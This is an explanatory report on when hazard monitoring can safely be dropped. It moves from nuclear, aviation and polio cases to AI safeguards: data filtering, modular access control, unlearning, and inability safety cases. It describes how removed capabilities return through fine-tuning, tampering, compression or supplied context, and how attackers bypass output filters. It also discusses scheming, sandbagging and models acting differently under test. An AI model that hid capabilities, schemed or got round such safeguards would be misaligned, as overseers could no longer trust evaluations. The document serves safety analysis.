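Arnie Gundersen, a nuclear engineer who has acted as an expert witness against the restart, disagreed. He told the same meeting that Holtec had damaged the tubes by neglecting the water chemistry. The NRC's documents neither prove nor disprove this. The staff's evidence about where the cracks are and when the signals began is more specific, and it makes the shutdown unlikely to be the main cause, though the shutdown could have made existing cracks worse.

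The cracks could have grown during the 20 months or so that the reactor ran after the 2020 inspection, or during the two years it then stood idle before the next one. Nobody can tell which, because no one inspected the generators when the reactor closed in the summer of 2022. Entergy had little reason to pay for an inspection of generators it expected to scrap, but for equipment that might be used again, a final set of readings is among the cheapest parts of monitoring to keep.

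The next inspection date depends on how fast the flaws grow, regardless of who was to blame for them. Holtec's engineers assumed that all the growth had happened while the reactor was running, which gives a faster rate than including the shutdown. They calculated an average of 9 per cent of the tube wall per year of full-power operation, compared with about 3 per cent in the previous forecast. On that basis they projected 1,292 flaws at the supports after another year and a half at full power. The tubes still met the strength criterion, though with little margin. The NRC staff saw no safety reason to prevent a start-up, but they questioned parts of the model and expected a more cautious revision.

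An operator that brings back an inspection programme should not assume that the old intervals still apply. The previous forecast had badly underestimated the cracking at the supports. The Advisory Committee advised inspectors to be especially vigilant in the first operating cycle and to scrutinise any rise in leakage between the two sides of the tubes. Leakage in the last years of operation was about one gallon a day, against a legal limit of 150, so an increase could be obvious long before it exceeded the limit.

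### Loading the fuel

In late August 2026, workers at Palisades began reloading fuel, a year after the operating requirements had returned. This was the right order, because the monitoring was in place before the hazard. Soon afterwards, a fuel assembly tipped 30 degrees after the loading machine released it. Michigan Public's *Fuel loading to resume at Palisades after workers remove damaged fuel assembly* reports that Holtec could not use its normal machine to retrieve the assembly and had a special canister built. Some residents called the method untested and unsafe, but the NRC approved it, and workers removed the assembly in October without incident. When loading resumed, Holtec and the NRC were still investigating why the assembly had tipped.

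By 30 November all 204 fuel assemblies were in the reactor and workers had bolted down its lid, according to World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026). The plant was in cold shutdown, with its cooling water below 93°C. Holtec still had to test the control and safety systems, heat and pressurise the cooling system, start the chain reaction and connect the generator to the grid. It had originally planned to generate power by late 2025.

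Fear of raising safety concerns is a less visible problem, but it may matter more for noticing the next fault. NRC inspectors concluded that the plant's quality assurance and supply chain departments had a "chilled work environment", meaning that employees might not raise concerns for fear of retaliation. Michigan Public's *Palisades submits plan to encourage workers to report safety concerns* (2026) says that an independent team will interview workers in December and report in January. The quality assurance programme had been formally back in force since August 2025, but it cannot work properly if the people who run it are afraid to report what they find.

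### Terminating actions in aviation

Aviation has a routine way to end inspections after a design change. If a type of aircraft develops a dangerous fault, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can issue an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order that may require owners to check for cracks every few hundred or few thousand flights. The directive can also name a modification, such as a stronger fitting, as a "terminating action". The repeated inspections continue on each aircraft until mechanics have installed the modification and recorded the work.

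This ties the relief to a specific part on a specific aircraft, which is stricter than a general finding that the fault has been fixed. The ordinary maintenance programme also continues, so someone will still look at the area occasionally. But the new part can also crack, and mechanics can install it badly.

On 1 April 2011, a hole about five feet long opened in the roof of a Boeing 737-300 on a Southwest Airlines flight from Phoenix. The crew landed safely. The skin had torn along a lap joint, where two panels overlap and are riveted together. Boeing had redesigned this joint after cracking in older 737s, and did not expect the new version to need fatigue inspections until an aircraft had made 60,000 flights, but this one had made fewer than 40,000.

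Within days the FAA ordered inspections of similar aircraft once they reached 30,000 flights, and every 500 flights after that. Southwest found small cracks in several more of its 737s. The new joint was built in at the factory rather than installed as a terminating action under a directive, but Boeing had likewise reasoned that a better design made early inspections unnecessary.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, blamed the way workers had installed a roof panel when they built the aircraft. Many of the rivet holes did not line up. Boeing's calculation may have been right for a joint made to the drawing, but this joint did not match the drawing. An engineer who ends inspections because of a modification should therefore have someone check the finished work, and then inspect a few of the most heavily used aircraft well before the predicted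 life runs out.

### Withdrawing the type 2 polio vaccine

In April and May 2016, 155 countries and territories switched from an oral vaccine against all three types of poliovirus to one that left out type 2. The switch removed a protection, but surveillance for the virus continued. The case is relevant to retiring monitoring because the decision rested on proof that a hazard was absent, and the planners had prepared for its return.

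They had a strong reason to act because the type 2 part of the oral vaccine seemed to be doing more harm than good, like a reactor test that causes more shutdowns than it prevents. The vaccine contains live, weakened virus, which can spread from person to person where few people are immune and gradually regain the ability to paralyse. Nobody had detected naturally occurring ("wild") type 2 virus since 1999, but the type 2 part of the vaccine had caused over 90 per cent of the cases in vaccine-derived outbreaks.

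The World Health Organization's advisers on immunisation set five conditions for readiness:

1. Every country using the oral vaccine would introduce at least one dose of injected vaccine, which contains killed virus and still covers type 2.
2. Countries would have access to a licensed oral vaccine against types 1 and 3.
3. Surveillance and a plan for responding to type 2 outbreaks would be in place, with a stockpile of type 2 vaccine.
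4. Laboratories and manufacturers would destroy or secure their type 2 virus.
5. An independent commission would confirm that wild type 2 virus was gone, which it did in September 2015.

They also wanted vaccine-derived type 2 outbreaks to have stopped. The first condition was hard to meet because manufacturers could not make enough injected vaccine and many countries received it late.

Wild type 2 virus has not come back, so the commission seems to have been right. But vaccine-derived type 2 virus was still circulating, and after the switch it spread through a growing number of children who had no gut immunity to it. The injected vaccine protects a child from paralysis but does much less to stop the virus from spreading. Outbreaks followed in dozens of countries and paralysed more than 3,000 children.

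In 2024, a draft evaluation commissioned by the Global Polio Eradication Initiative, the partnership that had organised the switch, called the switch an "unqualified failure". The evaluators blamed the partnership for underestimating how much vaccine-derived virus remained before the switch, and for responding to outbreaks too slowly and with campaigns that were too small or poorly run. They did not conclude that withdrawing the type 2 component could never have worked.

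The planners had a trigger and a stockpile, but using the stockpile was risky because the vaccine contained the same live virus. A campaign that missed too many children could start another outbreak, and several did. That was a fair reason to require the approval of WHO's director-general before releasing any vaccine, but each delay gave the virus more time to spread. Since 2021, countries have had a new type 2 vaccine whose virus is less likely to regain its strength.

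Counting paralysed children was also a slow way to notice the virus. Only about one type 2 infection in 2,000 causes paralysis in someone without immunity. By the rule of three, a district with no cases could therefore have had as many as 6,000 infections. Testing sewage can reveal the virus earlier, but only where someone collects samples.

The commission had certified the absence of wild virus, but type 2 virus of any origin endangered children. To certify that the wider hazard was gone, it would have needed evidence that vaccine-derived virus had also stopped circulating, including where surveillance was weakest. Those were often the places where vaccination was poor and the virus was most likely to survive.

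## Judging whether a hazard has been designed out of an AI model

An inspector can check whether a bottling plant has got rid of its toxic gas by looking for cylinders in the shed. An AI model has no comparable part to inspect. A language model, for example, consists of numbers called weights, often billions of them, which a computer adjusts during training until the model is good at predicting text. Engineers don't add a
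 separate component for virology, so an inspector can't check that it has been removed. The model's ability to answer questions about viruses depends on many weights that also affect its other abilities.

Developers cannot tell what a model can do just by looking at its training material. Rathi and Radford recall in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some basic French from English documents that happened to contain a few French phrases.

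An evaluator can test a model with thousands of prompts, but the worst answer they find shows only that the model can do at least that much harm. Che, Casper and colleagues point out in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) that there are far more possible prompts of 20 tokens (words or parts of words) than particles in the known universe.

### How a missing capability can come back

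The test for physical plant began by supposing that the power, the software and the staff all fail together. For an AI model, it is more useful to ask what would bring the capability back:

- **More training.** Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new material. Some companies publish the weights of their models, and they cannot recall the copies.
- **Information and tools.** A user can paste the missing facts into the prompt or connect the model to a search engine.
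- **A later model.** The company may replace the model with one trained on different data, while the product keeps its name and its paperwork.

A hazard is removed if none of these routes leads back to the harm in any planned use. It is reduced if any route still does, but takes more work or results in less harm. It is controlled if the model keeps the capability and something else stops people from using it.

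### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

The most direct method is to filter the training data, so that the model never learns the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with weapons-related biology in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. One model was trained on the unfiltered data. For the others, a program flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious words. The stricter filter deleted every flagged document, about 8 per cent of those in the main phase of training. A milder version sent the flagged documents in the final phase to a second program, which judged their content and cleared almost half. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training.

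The researchers tested the models on facts related to biological weapons but harmless in themselves. Always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46 per cent on the standard multiple-choice test, so they dropped the questions that other models could guess from the options alone and added a format that showed the model no options. In that format the filtered models did no better than chance, and their scores in other subjects did not measurably fall.

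The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of biology papers, in up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this for far longer than models with earlier safeguards, which had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge.

Supplying the information in the prompt was much more effective. The researchers had another AI model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract. Circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, made this harder, but no defence worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and gave it the abstract. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can search for the information could read it without the model's help.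 That is a fair point about a single fact, but it is less reassuring if the user needs help understanding a hundred papers.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) puts the computing cost of a fine-tuning run to undo this kind of filtering at under $100. Suitable data may be a bigger obstacle, because the biology papers and test questions used in this field cost over $200,000 to put together, and really dangerous material would be harder to collect. The protection therefore depends partly on who can get the data, which the model's developer does not control.

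Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, found a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to score documents for harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They then trained pairs of models, one with the flagged documents and one without. On questions where guessing scores 25 per cent, accuracy fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. The share of above-chance performance that survived is

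(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.67

so the filter removed about a third of what the test could detect and left two-thirds. The unfiltered model was barely better than guessing, which makes the result a weak guide to more capable models. Chen and colleagues did not test whether prompts or fine-tuning could restore the lost knowledge. They also found that a filter's own test scores can mislead. The classifier that was best at sorting artificial documents slightly raised the weapons score when they added it to the filter for real ones.

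Larger models seem to lose more from filtering. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in and removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a 7,000th of the computing power. When whole documents were removed, the equivalent figure was about a 30th. But larger models also needed less fine-tuning to recover, relative to their earlier training. Rathi and Radford also mention that models which learn efficiently might pick up a skill from the few documents a filter misses.

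Maiwald and colleagues trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion weights to predict the properties of proteins, leaving viral proteins out of the training data. These models did worse than unfiltered ones on viral proteins, especially at the larger sizes, and about as well on most tests with other proteins. Restoring the lost performance took at most about 20 hours on one high-end chip, or less than $80. Most of the viral sequences are public, so getting the data is not much of an obstacle in this case.

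They also found that fine-tuning the largest filtered model on laboratory results for non-viral proteins, which the filter allowed, closed 63 per cent of its original gap in predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. The Wikipedia text in *Deep Ignorance* had no such effect, perhaps because it had little to do with the missing subject. A company that adapts a filtered model to a neighbouring field should therefore test it again.

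Second, the average hid large differences between viruses. Most of the drop came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, while predictions for the influenza family hardly changed. The overall score would have misled a reviewer worried about influenza.

Filtering hazardous knowledge out of a model's training data reduces the hazard but doesn't eliminate it, because someone can put the missing knowledge back. Outsiders also have trouble checking a developer's claim to have filtered its data. According to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), OpenAI reported filtering hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training data of its open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about such work.

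### A module that can be switched off

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, came closer to giving the inspector a part to look for. They added small modules to each layer of a model, one for each sensitive subject, beside a large shared core. The output of a layer for an input x is

core(x) + m₁ × module₁(x) + m₂ × module₂(x) + …

where each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. During training, a text on virology always adjusts the virology module but adjusts the shared core only some of the time. The company can then switch the module off for users who have no need of it.

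In a model with 800 million weights, the researchers built modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Switching a module off worked about as well as filtering the training data, and this held in models from 50 million to 5 billion weights. If a company wants several versions of a model, using modules takes much less training compute than filtering because one training run produces them all.

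A model can still have a capability when the module for it is absent. In the 800-million-weight model, the shared core learned from about half of the sensitive material. In an experiment with children's stories, a model with its module for stories about deadlines switched off predicted such stories as well as an ordinary model that had completed 61 per cent of its training. A model that had never seen stories about deadlines matched an ordinary model at 65 per cent of its training, presumably because stories on different themes have a lot in common.

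Roland and colleagues tried to restore the missing subjects by fine-tuning on about half a million tokens, roughly 1/600 of the amount used in *Deep Ignorance*. They expect that much more fine-tuning would partly restore them. Removing the module reduces the hazard for someone who receives only the version without it, as filtering does, but the hazard is only controlled at the company that keeps the module, because changing one setting brings the capability back.

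### Removing knowledge after training

Retraining a large model is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to remove knowledge from an already trained model, a process they call unlearning. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position* that the term should apply only when the altered model is nearly indistinguishable from one trained from scratch on the same data without the part to be forgotten.

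Many studies use an easier test, whether the model stops giving the right answer, which a model could pass by refusing every question on the subject. But a model that had never seen F might still get some answers partly right from general knowledge, so an extremely low score can suggest that the knowledge is hidden rather than absent. Even meeting the strict definition doesn't guarantee that the hazard is gone, because a model retrained without F may learn the same dangerous skill from the rest of D.

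Che and colleagues applied eight unlearning methods to a version of Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta, and then tried to recover the knowledge of hazardous biology that the methods were meant to remove. Guessing would score about 0.25 on a test of that knowledge.

| Condition | Score on the biology questions |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.70 |
| After unlearning | 0.24 to 0.32 |
| After the most effective prompt attack | 0.27 to 0.39 |
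| After the most effective attack on the model itself | 0.57 to 0.71 for seven methods, 0.36 for the other |

An evaluator who used only prompts might have concluded that most of these models had lost the knowledge. With the method that best balanced forgetting and usefulness, the model scored 0.26 after unlearning and 0.28 under the best prompt attack, but 0.66 once the researchers tampered with it. Fine-tuning could undo the unlearning within 16 steps. Only one method resisted tampering, with a score of 0.36, but it badly damaged the model, whose score on a conversation test fell from 0.78 to 0.12.

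A company can also undo unlearning by accident when it compresses a model. Developers often store each weight in fewer bits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) reports that existing unlearning methods fail when the weights are compressed to 4 bits. It proposes a more durable method, but tests it only on multiple-choice questions and does not present it as a complete solution.

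On this evidence, unlearning controls the hazard without removing it. Taking the cap off the Therac-25's up-arrow key similarly blocked one way of reaching the fault but left the fault in the machine. Evidence that a particular method does better should include tests after fine-tuning and compressing the model, as well as tests with prompts.

### Limiting tools, permissions and outputs

A company can instead leave a dangerous capability in the model and restrict its outputs, for example with a filter that blocks harmful answers. Yoon and colleagues class this as an external control because the model's weights stay the same. How well this works depends on how hard people try to get round it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that sophisticated attackers given ten attempts could bypass models' safeguards about half the time.

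If every attempt had the same independent chance a of success, that would mean

1 − (1 − a)¹⁰ = 0.5

which gives an a of about 7 per cent. Fifty attempts would then succeed 97 per cent of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since an attacker can learn from failures and some defences may stop a whole class of attack. But the calculation shows why a filter that blocks 93 per cent of attempts is weak protection unless someone also notices repeated attempts and cuts the attacker off.

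Limits on tools and permissions can be stronger. Suppose the bottling works uses an AI model to manage its supplies. If the model can draft orders but has no account with any supplier, it cannot buy sulphur dioxide directly, however badly it behaves. The hazard is removed, but only for that action in that installation. If the model has an account and software is supposed to reject orders for sulphur dioxide, the hazard is only controlled, because the software may have a bug or the gas may appear under another name.

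A model that has no permission to place orders could still persuade a clerk to place one. A reviewer therefore has to trace every route from the model to the harmful act, including routes through people, shared passwords and other programs. The reviewer's conclusion also holds only until someone grants the model a new permission, which may take a few seconds and seem too minor to need a safety review. Reviewers can check for such changes by comparing the model's actual accounts and connections with the approved list.

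Limiting a model's tools and filtering its training data can support each other. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could train a model without sensitive knowledge and give only trusted users a database that supplies it. For everyone else, the model would have neither the knowledge nor access to the database, although users could still paste in material they found elsewhere.

### Proof under stated assumptions

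A mathematical proof can cover every possible input, which no amount of testing can. It is easiest to prove something about a simple device placed between the model and the world. Suppose the AI model at the bottling works also sets the pump that adds vitamin C to the waste water. If the pump runs too slowly, chlorine reaches the trout. Let y be the rate that the model requests, and m the rate needed to neutralise the most chlorine the works can discharge. A small controller sends the pump

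u = max(y, m)

and u is at least m whatever y is. The proof takes one line and remains valid if the company retrains the model, or if someone takes control of it.

The trout are safe only if the tank contains vitamin C, the pump delivers the rate it receives, and m is correct. If the works doubles its use of chlorine, the theorem will still be true but the fish may die. Ariane 5's software failed in a similar way when the rocket's speed exceeded what its designers had assumed. A proof therefore rules out one particular failure under its stated assumptions, and somebody has to keep checking those assumptions.

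Proving that a language model will never help anyone build a weapon is much harder, because "help" must first be defined exactly. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a ban on helping with bombs should cover only step-by-step instructions or also general chemistry. This is a policy question that mathematics cannot settle. Until people agree on a definition, a proof may cover only something narrower, such as which programs the model can run. Such a proof is still useful if the harm depends on one of those programs.

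### Arguing that a model is unable to cause harm

Companies also use test results to argue that a model is not capable enough to be dangerous. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In an inability safety case, a company argues that its model could not cause a given harm even if it tried, so the company does not have to prove that the model's aims are good.

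Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published one in 2025 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concerned scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that the developers did not intend. In outline:

1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.
3. It therefore cannot cause severe harm by scheming.

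The conclusion follows if both premises are true. For the second premise, Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) gives results for 11 tests of situational awareness and five of stealth. The model never succeeded in 50 trials on eight of the awareness tests, and it had low success rates on three of the stealth tests. By the rule of three, 50 failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to about 6 per cent, which could matter for a model that a company runs thousands of times a day.

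Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined the argument from outside. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, with little contact with the company. They praised its clear structure and Google DeepMind's decision to publish the tests, but found important gaps:

- The case did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers had to choose their own thresholds, such as losses above $1 billion.
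- It did not specify whether the "model" included tools, long-term memory and other software around it.
- It covered "internal deployment" without explaining whether that meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.
- It did not explain what observed behaviour would make the argument invalid, although developers are actively trying to improve some of the abilities it assumes are missing.
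- It offered no proof that the model had not deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging.

The reviewers also disputed the first premise, which rests partly on the idea that ordinary oversight stops human employees from causing severe harm. They cited a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed 8.5 million computers in 2024, and a bad software release that cost the trading firm Knight Capital over $460 million in 45 minutes in 2012. Both were accidents, and Knight's loss falls below the reviewers' own threshold, so they are imperfect evidence about scheming. But they show that a single change can do enormous damage, even without stealth, before anyone stops it.

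Overall, the reviewers judged that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model did poorly on these tasks, but weak support to the claim that matters, that it lacked the same abilities in real use. Models can behave differently when they recognise a test, so a clean result may show only how a model behaves during testing.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) raise the more basic objection that many AI safety cases treat a system as safe because its developer has found no problem by the time of release. An aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and test flights are only part of the evidence. They would have AI safety cases include earlier decisions too, such as changing the training data to limit a model's knowledge of weapons.

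The main weakness of using an inability case to show that a hazard has been designed out is that the inability may be accidental. Nobody designed Gemini 2.5 Pro to be bad at stealth, so even if the argument is right and the hazard is absent from that model, nothing in the design keeps it out of the next one. A stronger case would explain the inability, for example with a record of what the developer left out of the training data, and would include an attempt to train the missing skill into the model. O'Brien and colleagues cite several researchers who regard resistance to such tampering as strong evidence that a model really lacks a capability. Such resistance would also make sandbagging a less likely explanation for the model's failure, though it could not rule it out.

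### The argument that some hazards can be designed out

Some researchers think it is too strict to require that no amount of effort could restore the capability. Few changes to a chemical plant would meet that standard. If an attacker needs rare data and expert help to make a filtered model dangerous, and could use both without the model, the model adds little to the danger. On this view, the developer has designed out its own contribution to the hazard, even though the hazard still exists.

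The protein results partly support this. The models needed data on a particular family of viruses to predict its proteins well, and did not readily generalize from other families. Maiwald and colleagues therefore see promise in combining filtering with controls on access to dangerous data. The argument is weaker where the data is already public, or where a model can infer the missing knowledge from ordinary science. Such inference becomes harder to rule out as models improve, and tests on today's models cannot show whether later ones could do it.

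Others, including Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, favour building non-agentic AI, which would answer questions and estimate probabilities but have no goals of its own and take no actions. A system without goals would have no reason to deceive its operators or resist being switched off. This is closer to Kletz's approach than filtering is, because it tries to avoid the source of the harm instead of adding protection.

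There are two main objections. A question-answering system can still help someone who wants to do harm, so at best this design removes the hazard of an AI pursuing its own aims and leaves the hazard of misuse. It is also easy to turn such a system into an agent. A programmer can ask it what to do next, have another program carry out the answer, report the result and ask again. Supporters can reply that the programmer has then built a different system, which needs its own safety case. This reply is reasonable if the developer controls how people use the model, but it helps little once the weights are public.

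Developers would also have to show that training had produced a system without goals, which is no easier to determine from the weights than whether a model knows virology. The non-agentic approach is promising, but no one has yet demonstrated that it removes the hazard. Verifying that a particular installation has no way to act is easier, because an inspector can check its accounts, connections and permissions.

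## Deciding which AI evaluations and monitors can be dropped

An AI company may drop an evaluation because the hazard is gone, the test has become too easy to be informative, the company has decided to stop tracking the risk, or the test costs too much. Outsiders can easily confuse these reasons, since all they see in each case is a result missing from the next report.

| Reason for dropping the test | What it implies about the hazard | What to do next |
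|---|---|---|
| The hazard is gone | The model cannot cause the harm by any route in its planned use | Replace the test with a design check |
| The test is saturated | The model may well be dangerous, since it passes almost every item | Find a harder test, or assume the hazard is present and add safeguards |
| The company no longer tracks the risk | Nothing | Find out whether anyone else tracks it |
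| The test costs too much | Nothing | Test less often or more cheaply, and estimate what that will miss |

A clear case of the top row would be a company that filtered dangerous biology out of a model's training data, showed that the knowledge could not easily return, and then stopped testing for it. None of the changes that Anthropic and OpenAI explain in their main safety policies fits that description. The closest one dropped a protection rather than a test. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company decided in October 2024 that models at its lower security level no longer needed protection against distillation, in which someone trains a copy of a model on its answers, on the grounds that these models had not reached potentially harmful levels of capability. The hazard was absent, but nobody had designed it out, and Anthropic noted that distillation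 remained a concern for more capable models.

### A risk that left the list and came back

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* removed persuasion from its tracked categories, the capabilities that the company measures before major releases. To be tracked, a capability must create a risk that is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said that persuasion did not meet these criteria and that many of the problems needed solutions at the level of society. It did not argue that its models had become less persuasive, and it still prohibited political campaigning with its products and investigated influence operations.

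The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing. He quoted the previous version's top threshold, a model able to talk almost anyone into acting on a belief that went against their interests. Such a model could surely do severe harm, so a better argument for dropping the category would have been that this level of persuasion is implausible or too hard to measure.

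Thirteen months later, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* included the risk again, under the name "harmful manipulation". OpenAI (2026) published it to explain how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union, and the EU's code of practice lists manipulation as one of four risks that companies must always assess. The new framework also sets a much lower severity threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. Whether persuasion counts as a serious risk therefore depends partly on where someone sets the threshold, as did the disagreement between French and American regulators over hydrogen recombiners.

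OpenAI describes its work on manipulation as exploratory and prefers to monitor models after release rather than test them beforehand. The framework sets out three levels of capability for each of the other risks but none for manipulation, although the EU code calls for measurable levels for all four risks. The published framework is a summary, so the full version may include levels for manipulation.

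OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of subjects for further research, but for a different reason. It said that nobody could fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and it expected nuclear risks to be substantially more severe. An outsider would be badly wrong to take the missing test as a sign that the risk was minor.

### Saturated tests and expensive ones

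A test is saturated when models get nearly every question right, so it cannot distinguish a capable model from a more capable one. OpenAI explains that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a dangerous level, but a high score does not establish that it has. Once models score high on such a test, developers can no longer use it to rule out a dangerous level, which was its only use.

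In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It had already committed to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. This was sensible, because the company treated the weakening of its tests as a reason to do more work.

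Bengio and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that new models might help people develop biological weapons. Once a company has done this, another test designed to rule out the danger is unlikely to change what it does. The company can reasonably drop that test if it keeps the safeguards and its testers instead check whether they work and whether the model is nearing the next threshold. It should record why it stopped, or someone may later find no recent evidence of danger and conclude that the safeguards are unnecessary.

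Anthropic, for example, cut back its testing schedule to save effort. Until October 2024 its policy called for comprehensive tests every three months. It then changed the policy to call for them after six months' worth of improvements made after a model's initial training, or after a fourfold increase in effective compute, which counts better training methods as well as more computing power. Anthropic had found that the three-month interval led teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones. It also admitted that its latest round had finished three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model.

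Testing half as often can mean finding a hazard sooner if the tests improve enough. Suppose a dangerous capability appears at a random time between tests, and each round of tests has an independent chance s of detecting it. If T is the time between rounds, the average delay before detection is

T × (1/s − ½)

If tests every three months catch the capability half the time, the average delay in detecting it is 3 × (2 − 0.5) = 4.5 months. Tests every six months have the same delay if they catch it 80 per cent of the time, since 6 × (1.25 − 0.5) = 4.5. But a test that leaves out an important technique will probably miss the same capability again next time, which strengthens the case for better tests. Anthropic's explanation doesn't include detection rates, so an outsider can't check whether the change was worthwhile.

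A test can also be misleading. In 2025 OpenAI moved away from rerunning its capability evaluations on models with safeguards on, calling this approach flawed, and began assessing each safeguard separately.

### When companies allow themselves less protection

Anthropic's current policy has no procedure for removing a safeguard once its hazard is gone. If a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises to "maintain or improve" its existing protections. A model without that ability would presumably fall outside the promise, but the policy does not specify what evidence would show that a model lacks it.

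The company has more freedom with the other safeguards it describes in its risk reports, which it publishes every three to six months. It can depart from those descriptions if it tracks noteworthy changes and reports them, generally in the next report. It says it should try hard to keep lasting changes from significantly increasing the risk. The public could therefore learn that a safeguard was reduced several months after it happened.

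The policy as a whole has also become less strict. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that the first version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability. As recently as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Since February 2026, the company has separated what it will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. It argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. That argument may be right about competition, but it is not evidence that a hazard has shrunk.

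OpenAI's framework explicitly allows it to reduce safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another company has released a system with similarly dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge it publicly, and remain more protective than the other company. The reasoning resembles the break-even rule for monitors. If an attacker can use the other model, OpenAI's safeguard prevents little harm, even though the hazard is unchanged. But the other company might fix its safeguards a month later, and the framework includes no trigger for restoring OpenAI's own.

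*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares the safety frameworks of 12 developers with risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The median score was 18 per cent, and Anthropic had the highest, at 34 per cent. The scores depend on the researchers' judgement and measure what companies have written rather than what they do. More usefully, the researchers found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification. They also warn that companies that measure risk relative to competitors could all lower their standards together. A changelog with reasons lets outsiders see whether a reduction was justified, but it doesn't prevent this collective decline.

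### "Similarly safe or safer" models in the EU

The EU has a more formal test for doing less. The AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, and companies can use a voluntary code of practice to comply. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company can skip some of the work for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The comparison covers one risk at a time, and the new model qualifies if:

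- the company foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen
- the new model scores no higher on quick benchmarks of general ability and of the abilities relevant to the risk, ignoring differences too small to matter
- the company knows of no other difference, including in safeguards, that could materially increase the risk

*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that releases large, medium and small models together. If the company shows that the largest is safe and applies similar safeguards to the others, it has little extra work to do for them.

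A company with a qualifying model does not have to bring in independent evaluators for that risk, or give outside evaluators free access to study the model after release. If the model qualifies for every risk the company has identified, the company can also stop its six-monthly updates to its safety report. It still has to run its own tests on the model, monitor how people use it and report serious incidents.

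These conditions can be met while the hazard remains. The reference model may be able to help with a weapon and be acceptable only because of its safeguards. If so, the new model needs safeguards that are just as good. A reference model that was on sale before the chapter was published need not have had the full assessment, provided the company has no other reason to consider its risks unacceptable. Newer reference models must have completed the full process. On a natural reading, a model that used the exemption therefore cannot be the reference for the next one, which prevents small increases in capability from building up along a chain of exempt models.

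If the reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped. This trigger for reinstating the work is clear, but the response is slow, and the European Commission's chapter requires faster responses in other cases. A company's report must list the foreseeable conditions under which its case for safety would fail, a list the outside reviewers found missing from Google DeepMind's case on scheming. A company must update its report if one of those conditions occurs, if the model gains new tools that materially change what it can do, or if a similar model is involved in a serious incident. If the company deliberately changes the model, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

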